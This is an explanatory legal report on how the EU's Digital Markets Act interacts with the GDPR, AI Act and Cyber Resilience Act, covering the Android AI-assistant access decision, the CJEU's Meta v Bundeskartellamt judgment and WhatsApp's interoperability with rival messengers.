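# When EU competition rules meet AI, privacy and security rules

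## The four laws, who enforces them, and where they pull apart

Four European Union laws now apply to the same phones, search engines, messaging services and AI assistants. The Digital Markets Act (DMA), adopted in 2022, obliges the largest platforms to open their systems and some of their data to rivals. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016, limits what anyone may do with information about people. The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) sets duties for those who build and use AI, and the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) sets security requirements for hardware and software; both were adopted in 2024. While the DMA pushes platforms to let others in, the other three laws often give them reasons to be careful about whom they let in and how much access they give.

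A recent case involves all four laws. On 16 July 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, ordered Google to give other companies' AI assistants access to eleven features of its Android operating system. One is screen automation, which the Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* page explains with a shopping list. The user asks an assistant to buy what is on the list, and the assistant opens it in a separate virtual window and reads it. The assistant then opens the supermarket's app and taps through the order as a person would, while the user does something else. Android already has a function for this, called Computer Control, which Google had reserved for its own services, such as the Gemini assistant.

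If a rival asks for the same access, the DMA requires Google to grant it free of charge. Under the GDPR, the rival needs a legal ground to read the screen and may take only what the task requires, but the screen may also show other people's messages. The CRA requires manufacturers to limit a product's points of attack, and a channel that lets one app operate the others is a very attractive target. The AI Act requires the assistant's provider to make clear to users that they are dealing with a machine. If the assistant runs on one of the most capable models, that model's maker must also assess and reduce the risks the model creates. The Commission's solution lets Google admit only assistants that meet objective privacy and security standards, and involves independent certifiers in checking compliance. The Commission adds that the GDPR and the CRA continue to apply, but leaves open what happens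 if Google, a rival and a data protection authority disagree about what those laws require.

### What each law requires

The DMA aims to make digital markets "contestable and fair", meaning that newcomers can realistically enter them and platforms do not dictate one-sided terms. It binds only gatekeepers, the companies that the Commission has designated because businesses depend on them to reach customers. A company is presumed to be a gatekeeper if it had EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last year, and its service also has at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. The Commission designates companies service by service. Eligible services include operating systems, search engines, messaging services and virtual assistants, but AI chatbots are not listed separately.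 Only the Commission enforces the DMA, although national competition authorities may investigate and report to it. It can fine a gatekeeper up to 10% of worldwide turnover, or up to 20% for repeating a similar infringement within eight years. The law has applied since 2 May 2023, and a gatekeeper has six months to comply once the Commission lists its service. For the first group, which included Google, Apple and Meta, the deadline was in March 2024.

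Three of the DMA's duties cause most of the tension with the other laws. Article 6(7) concerns interoperability, the ability of a rival's product to work with the gatekeeper's system. The gatekeeper must give makers of services and devices access, free of charge, to the same hardware and software features that its own products can use. The access must be "effective", which the Commission interpreted in the Android decision as ruling out needlessly cumbersome settings, extra friction for the user, and any condition that the rival be the phone's default assistant. Article 6(7) also lets the gatekeeper take strictly necessary and proportionate measures to protect the integrity of its system, and Apple has relied heavily on this clause.

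Article 6(11) requires a gatekeeper that runs a search engine to give competing search engines its ranking, query, click and view data. It may charge for the data on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, and it must anonymise any personal data. Article 7 requires gatekeepers to connect their messaging services with those of any provider that asks. This duty covers text messages and files between two people from the start, group chats within two years of designation, and voice and video calls within four. The gatekeeper must keep the same level of security across the connection, including end-to-end encryption where it offers that to its own users.

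The GDPR, which has applied since 25 May 2018, protects people's rights when others process their personal data and keeps that data moving freely within the EU. It binds every company or public body that decides how and why to process personal data, whatever its size, and those that process the data on its behalf. Three provisions recur in the cases. Article 5(1)(c) sets out data minimisation, which means that personal data must be adequate, relevant and limited to what the purpose requires. Article 6 requires a legal ground, such as consent or a legal obligation, for each use. Article 25 requires companies to build data protection into their products from the start. Truly anonymous data fall outside the law, so the definition of anonymous matters a great deal. Independent national authorities enforce the GDPR, and the authority at a company's main EU establishment takes the lead when the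 company is active in several countries. The Irish authority leads for Google, Apple and Meta. The maximum fine under Article 83 is €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The AI Act aims to promote trustworthy AI while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. It binds providers, who develop AI systems or models and put them on the market, and deployers, who use AI systems professionally. Three groups of provisions matter here. Article 50 sets transparency duties. Articles 53 and 55 cover general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. Providers of such models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce that risk and report serious incidents. Articles 8 to 15 cover high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and Article 15 sets their cybersecurity requirements.

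In July 2026 the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation, changed the timetable and who supervises what. The AI Office, a unit of the Commission, already supervised general-purpose models. It is now also solely responsible for supervising most AI systems built on a model from the same provider or corporate group, and AI systems inside the very large platforms and search engines that the Digital Services Act covers. National market surveillance authorities supervise the rest. So the AI Office oversees an assistant from a company that trains its own models, while a national authority would normally oversee a start-up's assistant that runs on another company's model.

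Fines under Article 99 can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for prohibited practices, and €15 million or 3% for most other breaches. The limit is the higher of the two figures, or the lower one for small and medium-sized firms. Article 101 sets the same 3% ceiling for makers of general-purpose models, and the Omnibus changed none of these amounts. The prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025, the duties for general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and most other provisions, including the Commission's power to fine model makers, since 2 August 2026. The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. It also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent,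 and the bans took effect on 2 December 2026.

The CRA covers "products with digital elements", which include phones, operating systems and most apps. Its duties fall mainly on manufacturers, with lighter ones for importers and distributors. Under Annex I, manufacturers must, among other things, protect the product against unauthorised access, ensure it processes only the data it needs, and limit its attack surfaces, "including external interfaces", which covers an interface for a rival's assistant. National market surveillance authorities enforce the CRA, and Article 64 sets the highest fine at €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The law entered into force on 10 December 2024. Its main requirements apply only from 11 December 2027, but since 11 September 2026 manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first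 warning due within 24 hours. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance* (2026) update lists this reporting duty among the quarter's main changes.

Google must open most of the Android features by 1 August 2027, four months before the CRA's main requirements and the first of the AI Act's high-risk rules apply. It will therefore design the interfaces first and have to show afterwards that they comply with the CRA.

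The maximum fines also differ. For a company with €300 billion in worldwide turnover, they are €30 billion under the DMA, €12 billion under the GDPR, €9 billion for most breaches of the AI Act and €7.5 billion under the CRA. These maximums are a poor guide to what a regulator will actually impose, but a gatekeeper unsure whether it is about to break the DMA or one of the other laws has a financial reason to worry about the DMA first.

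The Commission enforces the DMA and most of the part of the AI Act that concerns big developers. In slides reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025), the Commission told member states that cooperation was ensured because the AI Office sits inside the institution that enforces the DMA. That is a fair point about the DMA and the AI Act, though two departments of the same institution can still disagree. The arrangement doesn't ensure cooperation with the GDPR's authorities, which are independent of the Commission by law, or with the 27 sets of national authorities that enforce the CRA.

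### How the Commission specifies a duty

The Android order came out of a specification proceeding, the DMA's procedure for turning a broad duty into concrete instructions. Under Article 8, the Commission opens the proceeding on its own initiative or at the gatekeeper's request, which it may refuse. Within three months it sends the gatekeeper preliminary findings with the measures it is considering, and it publishes a summary so that rivals and other interested parties can comment. The gatekeeper gets at least 14 days to respond. A committee of member state representatives then gives a non-binding opinion, and the Commission must adopt its decision within six months of opening the proceeding. It opened the Android proceeding on 27 January 2026 and decided eleven days before the deadline.

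The measures must be effective and proportionate to the circumstances of the gatekeeper and the service. The Commission may reopen the matter if the facts change, if it relied on wrong information, or if the measures do not work. The procedure covers the duties in Articles 6 and 7. It also covers those in Article 5, which include limits on combining personal data across services, but only if the Commission suspects circumvention.

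In a non-compliance case under Article 29, the Commission asks whether the gatekeeper has broken the law. It aims to finish within twelve months, whereas the six months for specification are a deadline. If it finds a breach, it orders the company to stop and may fine it. Three non-compliance decisions within eight years count as systematic non-compliance, which allows the Commission to impose remedies as drastic as a break-up if they are proportionate and necessary. A specification decision finds no breach, carries no fine and does not count towards the three, but it is binding. Ignoring the specified measures is itself an infringement, with the same 10% ceiling on fines, and the Commission can add daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. Even after a specification decision, the Commission can still bring a non-compliance case over the same duty.

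The forward-looking procedure has a clear advantage in handling conflicts with other laws, because the Commission can build privacy and security conditions into the measures before anyone shares data or opens an interface. But six months is a short time to settle questions such as how to anonymise billions of search queries, and Article 8 does not require the Commission to obtain the view of a data protection or cybersecurity authority before it decides. Under Article 37, it may consult national authorities but does not have to. Any firmer duty has to come from the EU treaties, which require EU and national authorities to cooperate sincerely.

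### Why none of the four outranks the others

All four laws are regulations, adopted by the European Parliament and the Council under the ordinary legislative procedure. Under Article 288 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a regulation binds directly in every member state, and the treaties do not rank one regulation above another. So a court cannot strike down part of the DMA because it conflicts with the GDPR, or vice versa.

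The treaties and the Charter of Fundamental Rights, which has the same legal value as the treaties, rank above these laws. Article 8 of the Charter guarantees the protection of personal data, and the GDPR sets out that right in detail. This does not mean that the GDPR outranks the DMA. The Charter also protects the freedom to conduct a business, and its Article 52 allows the legislature to limit most rights, including data protection, if the limit is set out in law, respects the essence of the right and is proportionate. But the Charter rules out any reading of the DMA that would breach Article 8 of the Charter, so where the DMA's wording leaves a choice, courts must choose the reading that respects the right.

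A specification decision ranks below the four laws because it is an implementing act that gets its legal force from the DMA. If a gatekeeper could comply with such a decision only by breaching the GDPR, it could ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision and would have a strong argument.

### The clauses that link the laws

The legislature foresaw overlaps. The most important clause is the last sentence of Article 8(1) of the DMA, which requires the gatekeeper to ensure that the way it carries out its duties "complies with applicable law", in particular the GDPR, the ePrivacy Directive on confidential communications, and legislation on cyber security and product safety. The CRA did not exist when the legislature wrote this, but it is clearly legislation on cyber security. The AI Act is not on the list, but it still counts as applicable law because the list only gives examples.

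The wording of this clause favours a strict reading, under which a gatekeeper has to find a solution that opens its system and also complies with the GDPR. Gatekeepers will be inclined to treat the clause instead as a defence that excuses them from a duty when it conflicts with the GDPR. But the sentence just before the clause requires the same measures to be effective in achieving the DMA's objectives, and both sentences address the gatekeeper. The DMA's few exceptions also support the strict reading. Article 10 allows the Commission to exempt a gatekeeper from a duty on grounds of public health or public security, and Article 9 allows it to suspend a duty that threatens the company's economic viability in the EU. Privacy is not a ground under either article.

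Article 13(5) applies when a rival needs users' consent to receive their data. The gatekeeper must either help the rival obtain that consent or meet the privacy rules in another way, for instance by supplying anonymised data. It may not make the rival's consent request more burdensome than its own.

Recital 12, in the DMA's preamble, adds that the act applies "without prejudice" to other EU laws on the same services, meaning that it leaves them unchanged, and names the GDPR first. Recitals guide interpretation and are not binding by themselves, but this one makes it very hard to argue that the DMA implicitly loosened the GDPR. The Commission and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, took the same position when they consulted on joint guidelines. The Commission's *Consultation on joint guidelines on the interplay between DMA and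 GDPR* (2025) page describes the two laws as "independent regulatory frameworks with complementary objectives".

Article 2(7) of the AI Act, which the Omnibus reworded, provides that the Act "shall not affect" the GDPR, apart from two provisions on particular uses of data. One of these, the new Article 4a, permits companies in exceptional cases to process sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin, to find and correct bias in AI. This is a smaller departure from the GDPR than it appears, because the GDPR itself allows such processing where a law provides for it on grounds of substantial public interest, and the Omnibus's preamble presents Article 4a as such a law.

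The CRA's clause on AI instead lets compliance with one law count under another. Under Article 12, a high-risk AI system that meets the CRA's essential security requirements counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act, so far as the manufacturer's EU declaration of conformity covers them. The AI Act's requirements on accuracy and robustness remain separate. The Omnibus copied the rule into Article 42(3) of the AI Act. The rule will not cover most phone assistants unless someone puts them to a use that the AI Act lists as high-risk.

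Article 1(7) of the DMA forbids national authorities to take decisions "which run counter to" a Commission decision under that law, and Article 39(5) applies the same rule to national courts. Read literally, Article 1(7) would also bind data protection authorities, but that reading is open to serious doubt because the Charter requires those authorities to be independent and Article 1(7) directly follows a paragraph about competition law.

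### Two old maxims and their limits

When two laws of equal rank conflict, the more specific law traditionally prevails over the more general one, and the later law over the earlier one.

The special-law rule works where one law regulates a subset of what the other regulates. The DMA and the GDPR don't fit this pattern, because the DMA binds only a handful of companies while the GDPR covers only personal data, so either could be seen as the special law. The rule works better for single provisions. For example, the GDPR allows companies to share personal data on several grounds, but Article 6(11) of the DMA specifically requires gatekeepers to anonymise the personal search data they share. A gatekeeper cannot meet that duty by sharing identifiable queries on some other GDPR ground.

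The later-law rule is less useful because it presumes that the later legislature meant to displace the earlier law, and Recital 12 of the DMA and Article 2(7) of the AI Act state the opposite. Applied mechanically, the rule would make the DMA prevail over the GDPR, which is six years older, and the AI Act and the CRA prevail over the DMA. The rule can still settle which version of a single law applies, as with the Omnibus's new dates for high-risk AI.

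### Contradiction and tension

Neither rank nor the maxims decide much, so in each case it helps to ask whether the laws contradict each other. They do when the same company, on the same facts, cannot obey one without breaking the other. If it can obey both, but doing so is harder or more expensive than obeying one, the laws are only in tension.

Many apparent contradictions disappear once it is clear whom each law binds. In the shopping example, the DMA requires Google to give the assistant access to the screen, while the GDPR's duties on handling the contents fall mainly on the company behind the assistant. Other contradictions disappear because one law supplies the permission another requires. Article 6(1)(c) of the GDPR allows a company to process personal data where EU law obliges it to, provided the obligation serves a public interest and is proportionate. A duty under the DMA may therefore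 provide the legal ground for sharing data, although it is debatable how precise the duty must be, and data minimisation still applies.

The hard cases are matters of degree, as with search data. Let *p* be the weakest anonymisation that protects people well enough, and *q* the strongest that leaves the data useful to a competing search engine. If *p* is no greater than *q*, any strength from *p* to *q* satisfies both the GDPR and the DMA, and the parties are arguing about which to choose. If *p* is greater than *q*, no strength satisfies both laws, so they conflict for that data set. Real anonymisation has more than one dimension, so careful design can help. A contract that forbids re-identification, backed by audits, may reduce the risk to people without removing detail from the data. This lowers *p* and can create a range that satisfies both laws.

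Data protection authorities have the main say over *p* and the Commission over *q*, so laws that are compatible as written can still lead to contradictory orders. If the Commission ordered Google to include a certain field in the search data and the Irish authority prohibited Google from releasing it, Google could not obey both, however well it designed the transfer.

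## Meta and the German competition authority: the judgment on who decides

No EU law specifies what happens when a competition authority and a data protection authority disagree about the GDPR. The closest thing to a rule is a judgment in a case about Facebook that the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, issued on 4 July 2023. The case began before the DMA existed and concerned a national authority, so the judgment does not directly settle who decides GDPR questions when the Commission applies the DMA.

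### The order against Facebook

In February 2019 Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt (2019), prohibited Facebook (now Meta) from combining its users' data without their voluntary consent. People could use the social network only if they let the company collect data about them elsewhere and attach it to their Facebook accounts. The data came from the company's other services, such as Instagram and WhatsApp, and from outside websites and apps that used Facebook's tools. A page with a "Like" button sent data to Facebook as soon as it loaded, even if the visitor never clicked the button.

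The authority estimated that Facebook had 23 million daily users in Germany and more than 95% of the market for social networks. Because these users had no realistic alternative, it did not regard ticking a box as voluntary consent. It classified the terms as an exploitative abuse, meaning that a dominant company was imposing unfair conditions on its customers, and used the GDPR to judge whether the terms were unfair. Facebook could still combine the data of people who agreed, but it could not exclude those who refused. The authority did not object to the data that Facebook collected on its own site.

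In *Why We Disagree With the Bundeskartellamt*, Facebook executives Cunnane and Shanbhag (2019) replied that the GDPR makes data protection regulators, "not competition authorities", responsible for judging compliance, which in Facebook's case meant the Irish Data Protection Commission. They also disputed that Facebook was dominant, saying that over 40% of social media users in Germany did not use it.

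The point about the Irish regulator is serious. The lead-authority system spares companies 27 different readings of the GDPR, and it would mean little if every competition authority could interpret that law as it liked.

Germany later answered the criticism in a note for the OECD's *The intersection between competition and data privacy* (2024), arguing that the Bundeskartellamt had never applied data protection law and had only taken a standard from it. This is hard to reconcile with the authority's 2019 announcement that Facebook's terms violated European data protection rules.

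Meta appealed to the Higher Regional Court in Düsseldorf, which suspended the order in August 2019. Germany's Federal Court of Justice lifted the suspension in June 2020. In March 2021 the Düsseldorf court paused the case and asked the CJEU whether a competition authority may find, in an abuse case, that a company's terms breach the GDPR, and whether it may do so while the lead data protection authority is investigating the same terms. The court also asked about the GDPR itself, including whether people can freely consent to data processing by a dominant company.

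### The CJEU's procedure

In *Case C-252/21* (2023) the CJEU held that a competition authority investigating an abuse of dominance may find that a company has breached the GDPR. The GDPR's rules on cooperation address only data protection authorities, and nothing in the GDPR prohibits a competition authority from considering whether a company complies with it. Access to personal data has become an important part of competition between digital companies, so ignoring data protection rules would make competition law less effective. A company's compliance with the GDPR may be "a vital clue" to whether it is competing by normal means.

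The CJEU then attached conditions, which it derived from the duty of sincere cooperation. Under Article 4(3) of the Treaty on European Union, EU and national authorities must assist each other and respect each other's powers. For a competition authority that wants to rule on the GDPR, the CJEU turned this general duty into a procedure:

1. The authority may make a finding on GDPR compliance only if it needs that finding to establish an abuse of dominance.
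2. It must check whether the competent national data protection authority, the lead authority or the CJEU has already decided on the same or similar conduct. If so, it cannot depart from that decision, but it may still draw its own conclusions under competition law.
3. It must consult the data protection authorities if it is unsure how far an existing decision reaches, if they are examining the same or similar conduct, or if nobody has investigated and it believes that the conduct breaches the GDPR. The aim is to clear up its doubts or to establish whether it has to wait for their decision.
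4. The data protection authority must reply within a reasonable time. It must share the information it has that could settle the question or, where appropriate, say that it intends to start the GDPR's own procedure for reaching a decision with its counterparts in other countries.
5. If no reply comes within a reasonable time, or if the data protection authorities do not object, the competition authority may continue.

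The competition authority may never take over enforcement of the GDPR. Any measures it imposes must rest on competition law, and it cannot use the powers that the GDPR reserves for data protection authorities, such as the power to impose GDPR fines. The EDPB's *Position paper on Interplay between data protection and competition law* (2025) emphasises that the competition authority's view of the GDPR does not replace that of the data protection authorities.

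The Bundeskartellamt appeared to have met these conditions before they were written down. In October and November 2018 it contacted the German federal data protection commissioner, the Hamburg commissioner and the Irish authority. They confirmed that they were not investigating similar facts, and none objected. In *Getting clued into the interplay between data protection regulation and competition law* (Kluwer Competition Law Blog, 2023), Ribera Martínez nevertheless reads the judgment as an implicit reprimand to the German authority for overstretching its powers. That seems too strong, since the CJEU found that the authority appeared to have cooperated as it should.

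The CJEU left the final check on this point to the Düsseldorf court, which never made it. Meta negotiated with the Bundeskartellamt and withdrew its appeal. The order became final in October 2024, more than five and a half years after the authority issued it. According to the Bundeskartellamt's *Facebook proceeding concluded* (2024), users can now choose which Meta services share their data and can keep data from outside websites and apps separate from their Facebook data.

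The CJEU left gaps in the procedure, such as how long a "reasonable time" is. It implied that an objection from a data protection authority can delay a competition case, but set no limit on the delay. It also did not say what happens to a competition decision if a data protection authority later concludes that the company had complied with the GDPR.

### A worked example

Suppose a food-delivery app with its main EU office in the Netherlands dominates the Spanish market, and customers can order only if they let the app track their location all day. The Spanish competition authority suspects that this term exploits people who have no real alternative. Its case depends on whether the tracking breaches the GDPR, so it may examine that question. If it suspected the app only of selling below cost to drive out rivals, it would have no reason to examine GDPR compliance.

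The Spanish authority discovers that the Dutch data protection authority, which takes the lead because the app's main office is in the Netherlands, decided two years ago that the app may track customers while their order is on its way. The Spanish authority must follow that decision. But it is unclear whether the decision also covers tracking during the rest of the day, so the Spanish authority has to ask the Dutch one.

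If the Dutch authority replies that its decision covers all-day tracking, the Spanish authority cannot treat the tracking as a breach of the GDPR. It could still find an abuse on other grounds, for example if the data helped the app shut out smaller rivals. If the Dutch authority opens a new investigation and asks the Spanish authority to hold off, the Spanish authority probably has to wait. If the Dutch authority does not reply within a reasonable time, the Spanish authority may conclude that the tracking breaches the GDPR, ban the term as an abuse and fine the company under competition law.

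### Whether the judgment binds the Commission

The CJEU's answer covers a competition authority "of a Member State" examining an abuse of dominance. The Commission is an EU institution, and under the DMA it doesn't have to prove dominance or abuse. Van de Waerdt nevertheless suggests in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (2023) that the same reasoning could apply to the Commission. This is convincing for most of the procedure.

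Some DMA duties depend on the GDPR, so the Commission hardly needs the CJEU's permission to consider it. Article 5(2), which draws on the German case, prohibits gatekeepers from combining personal data across services unless users have given consent as the GDPR defines it. The Commission has to interpret the GDPR to enforce this rule.

The duty to consult very likely also applies to the Commission. Article 4(3) binds the EU as well as the member states, as the EDPB points out in its position paper. The CJEU described sincere cooperation mainly as a duty of the member states because the case involved only national authorities. The DMA's six-month deadline for specification decisions would make consultation harder, because a "reasonable time" for a reply could be no more than a few weeks.

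It is much less clear whether the Commission would have to follow an earlier decision by a national data protection authority, such as the Irish one. The CJEU wanted authorities to apply the GDPR consistently, and a departure by the Commission would undermine that just as much as one by a national authority. But a national authority would then be limiting what an EU institution may order, whereas Article 1(7) of the DMA forbids national authorities to contradict the Commission's decisions. The Commission could accept the Irish authority's reading of the GDPR and remain free to choose any DMA measure compatible with it. National competition authorities are in a similar position, but the CJEU did not extend the rule to the Commission in this judgment.

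The ruling also lets a company process personal data where the law obliges it to, but only as far as is strictly necessary, according to the full answer on FRA's *CJEU Case C-252/21/ Judgement* page. A gatekeeper therefore cannot cite the DMA to justify handing over more personal data than its data-sharing duties strictly require.

### National law, security and AI

It is also unclear how far the judgment applies to national competition law. The Bundeskartellamt had relied on the German ban on abuse of dominance, but the CJEU based its answer on the EU ban, Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Brook and Eben, in *Case C-252/21 Meta Platforms V. Bundeskartellamt*, criticise the CJEU for missing a chance to clarify how EU competition law relates to national laws. This uncertainty probably makes little difference to the duty to consult, because under the judgment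 that duty arises when an authority applies the GDPR, whatever competition rule it is enforcing.

The CJEU gave data protection as one example of the rules outside competition law that an authority may need to examine. A competition authority could therefore also consider whether a dominant company complies with the CRA or the AI Act, and would then have to consult the authorities responsible for those laws. This would be awkward with the CRA, because it has no single lead authority and there will be few decisions to follow before its main requirements apply. The argument for deferring to the CRA's market surveillance authorities is also weaker, because the Charter does not guarantee their independence as it does that of data protection authorities.

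For general-purpose AI models, a national competition authority would have to consult the AI Office. If the Commission's own DMA staff need the AI Office's view, Article 4(3) does not help much, because it governs relations between the EU and its member states, not between two departments of one institution.

### Two penalties for the same conduct

Even if the authorities agree on what the GDPR requires, each of them may penalise the company. The Charter prohibits trying or punishing anyone twice for the same offence, and this extends to heavy administrative fines. The CJEU explained the limits of the rule in two judgments on 22 March 2022, which it summarised in *Duplication of proceedings and penalties of a criminal nature in competition law* (2022). In *bpost*, the Belgian postal regulator had fined the postal company €2.3 million over its discounts, and a court had annulled that fine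 in a final judgment. The competition authority had meanwhile fined bpost almost €37.4 million over the same discounts. The CJEU held that the facts determine whether the offence is the same, whatever law each authority applies. A second penalty is still possible if clear rules make it predictable, the authorities coordinate and act close together in time, and the total is proportionate to the offence. In *Nordzucker*, German and Austrian competition authorities had pursued the same sugar producers. Wahl (2022) explains in *CJEU Clarified Duplication of Punitive Administrative Proceedings in Competition Law* that two authorities enforcing the same cartel ban on the same facts have the same aim, so a second penalty cannot be justified. The DMA and the GDPR have different aims, so a company could in principle be fined under both for the same practice, but only if the authorities coordinate.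 If they consult each other early, courts are therefore also less likely to annul their fines.

### What authorities have done since

The clearest later examples come from competition authorities that consulted data protection authorities. In October 2023 the Bundeskartellamt accepted Google's promise not to combine user data across services without valid consent. According to the German note to the OECD, the Bundeskartellamt exchanged views with German data protection authorities and consulted the Commission extensively. Most of that coordination concerned the boundary with the DMA. The promise excludes combinations involving services that the Commission had designated under the DMA, but it still covers more than 25 others, including Gmail.

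In two cases against Apple, unlike in Meta, the dominant company presented its own rules as protection for users' privacy. Apple requires other companies' apps to ask permission through a prompt before they track users, but exempts its own apps. In France the Autorité de la concurrence (2025) fined Apple €150 million, drawing on an opinion in which the French data protection authority, the CNIL, observed that the extra pop-ups made other companies' apps excessively complex to use. The CNIL gave its opinions in 2020 and 2022, before the CJEU told competition authorities to consult data protection authorities.

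Italy's competition authority, the AGCM (2025), fined Apple €98.6 million after an investigation coordinated with the Commission and the Italian data protection authority. It relied partly on the data protection authority's opinion of August 2025. According to the AGCM's summary of the decision, Apple could have protected privacy equally well by means that restricted competition less. Neither case depended on whether Apple had breached the GDPR, so they are more useful as evidence that authorities can work together than as a test of the CJEU's procedure.

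Cooperation of this kind is easier in some member states than in others. When the EDPB surveyed them in September 2023, some had both legal requirements and working arrangements for cooperation, while others relied on informal, case-by-case contact. Germany allows its authorities to exchange confidential information, but the CJEU did not address such exchanges.

The EDPB and the Commission are now preparing joint guidelines on competition law and data protection, separate from their guidelines on the DMA and the GDPR. They had agreed to do so by March 2026, when the EDPB held a conference on cooperation between regulators. Digital Watch's *EDPB summarises conference on cross-regulatory cooperation in the EU* reports that speakers there wanted competition authorities to consider data protection only when relevant and case by case. That fits the CJEU's condition that a finding on the GDPR must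 be necessary.

At an online event on 15 October 2026, the two institutions were still asking companies and other interested parties what the guidelines should cover. The questions included whether data protection matters in merger reviews as well as abuse cases, and how a company's market position should affect the assessment of consent under the GDPR (EDPB, 2026). The CJEU partly answered the second question in 2023, when it held that dominance does not by itself make consent invalid but is an important factor, and that the company has to prove users consented freely. The organisers also asked what kind of exchange between authorities would be most useful, and under what conditions. The institutions could use the answers to set a normal deadline for replies in the guidelines and to explain what happens when a data protection authority objects.

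## WhatsApp and rival messengers: safeguards written into the duty itself

The CJEU had to devise its procedure because no legislation set out how competition and data protection authorities should share a case. For messaging services, the legislature tried to settle the substantive rules in advance. Article 7 of the DMA requires gatekeepers to exchange messages with rivals and sets the security and privacy conditions for doing so.

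Article 7 targets network effects. People use the messenger that their friends and colleagues already use, so a new app, even a better one, starts with nobody for its users to write to. If those users can reach people on WhatsApp, they can switch without persuading anyone else to follow. Meta is the only gatekeeper with designated messaging services, WhatsApp and Facebook Messenger. *WhatsApp users in Europe can now join group chats from another app* (Stan, 2026) reports that an EU court has upheld Messenger's designation. The article covers only services through which people write to each other, so AI chatbots cannot use it to gain access. The Commission ordered Meta to restore rival chatbots' access to WhatsApp in June 2026, but in a separate case.

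### The duty and its safeguards

The gatekeeper may not charge rivals for the connection. According to the European Commission's *Messaging Interoperability* page, it must publish a reference offer setting out the technical specifications and general terms, and must meet any reasonable request within three months. The duty covers only functions that the gatekeeper offers its own users. WhatsApp's deadlines were 7 March 2024 for chats between two people and 7 September 2025 for groups, and its deadline for calls is 7 September 2027. Messenger got six extra months for the first stage under Article 7, which lets the Commission extend a deadline if the gatekeeper shows that this is necessary for effective interoperability and security.

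Article 7(3) requires security, including end-to-end encryption, to be preserved. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender's and recipient's devices can decrypt a message. This rules out the easiest way to connect two messengers, a server in the middle that decrypts each message and re-encrypts it in the other app's format, because anyone who ran or hacked that server could read the messages. A rival without end-to-end encryption must therefore add it before connecting to WhatsApp.

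Article 7(8) allows the gatekeeper to collect and exchange with the rival only the personal data strictly necessary for effective interoperability. For instance, WhatsApp needs an address to deliver a reply, but not the contact list of the person at that address. Someone still has to decide what counts as strictly necessary, a question that the draft guidelines on the DMA and the GDPR also address.

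Article 7(9) allows the gatekeeper to take measures to protect the integrity, security and privacy of its service against a careless or malicious partner, whereas the exception for operating systems in Article 6(7) covers only integrity. The measures must be strictly necessary and proportionate, and the gatekeeper has to justify them, so Meta cannot turn a rival away by citing security in general terms. Under Article 7(7), the gatekeeper's users remain free to decide whether to use the connection.

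### Meta's terms for connecting

Meta published its reference offer for WhatsApp in March 2024 and the one for Messenger that September, and extended both to group chats in September 2025. According to Meta's *Messaging Interoperability* developer page, a rival that meets the eligibility requirements receives the detailed technical documents under a non-disclosure agreement. The rival then signs a contract, builds the connection, completes milestones and plans the launch with Meta.

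In an engineering post, Meta (2024) says it prefers partners to use the Signal Protocol, the encryption method that WhatsApp and Messenger also use, but accepts a compatible protocol if the partner can demonstrate the same security guarantees. A partner's app normally connects directly to Meta's servers and uses WhatsApp's message format. Meta argues that this lowers costs for newcomers, exposes personal data only to Meta's servers, and lets it run many of the checks it runs on its own users.

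Partners can instead place their own proxy server between their app and WhatsApp. This gives them more control over what their app receives and lets them keep their existing chat system. But Meta then loses its direct connection to the sender's phone, and with it some technical signals that help it recognise spam and scams. Whoever runs the proxy can also see the chat's metadata, such as who writes to whom and when. Meta therefore expected to impose additional requirements on partners that choose a proxy, and it would have to justify each of them under Article 7(9).

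### One message, step by step

Balsio, a Latvian work messenger formerly called BirdyChat, was one of the first two services to connect to WhatsApp. Suppose an architect on Balsio wants to write to a builder on WhatsApp.

1. The builder turns on third-party chats in WhatsApp's settings and selects Balsio. The architect turns on WhatsApp messaging in Balsio. Unless both do this, they cannot reach each other.
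2. The architect's app registers with WhatsApp. Balsio signs a digital token to prove that the architect owns the email address that identifies them on Balsio. WhatsApp checks the signature and gives the architect an internal identifier.
3. The architect enters the builder's phone number and writes a message. As BirdyChat's guide explains, the two accounts need no linking. The app encrypts the message on the phone and sends it to WhatsApp's server, either directly or through a proxy.
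4. WhatsApp's server passes the message to the builder's phone, which decrypts it. According to WABetaInfo, a site that follows WhatsApp's development, the builder can keep such chats in a separate inbox or combine them with the others.
5. If the architect attaches a photo, Balsio's server stores the encrypted file, and the builder's phone downloads it through a Meta proxy.

| Party | What it learns |
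|---|---|
| Builder | The message and the architect's email address |
| Architect | The builder's replies; the architect already had the phone number |
| Meta | Who is writing to whom and when, and technical details of the architect's connection if there is no proxy, but not the content |
| Balsio | That the architect uses the WhatsApp feature and when a reply triggers a notification; with a proxy, also who is writing to whom and when |

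Balsio's servers cannot read the message on its way, but Balsio's app handles the readable text on the architect's phone.

People learn more about each other in a group. GeekRadar's *WhatsApp opens group chats to Balsio in Europe. Here’s what members share* (2026) cites Balsio's privacy policy, under which all members can see each other's WhatsApp phone numbers and Balsio email addresses, even if they have never exchanged a message. Once someone has opted in, other people can add them to such a group, although Meta lets WhatsApp users choose who may do so. It is debatable whether sharing these contact details meets the "strictly necessary" test. Members need to know who is speaking, but a name and a hidden identifier might be enough.

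### Objections and replies

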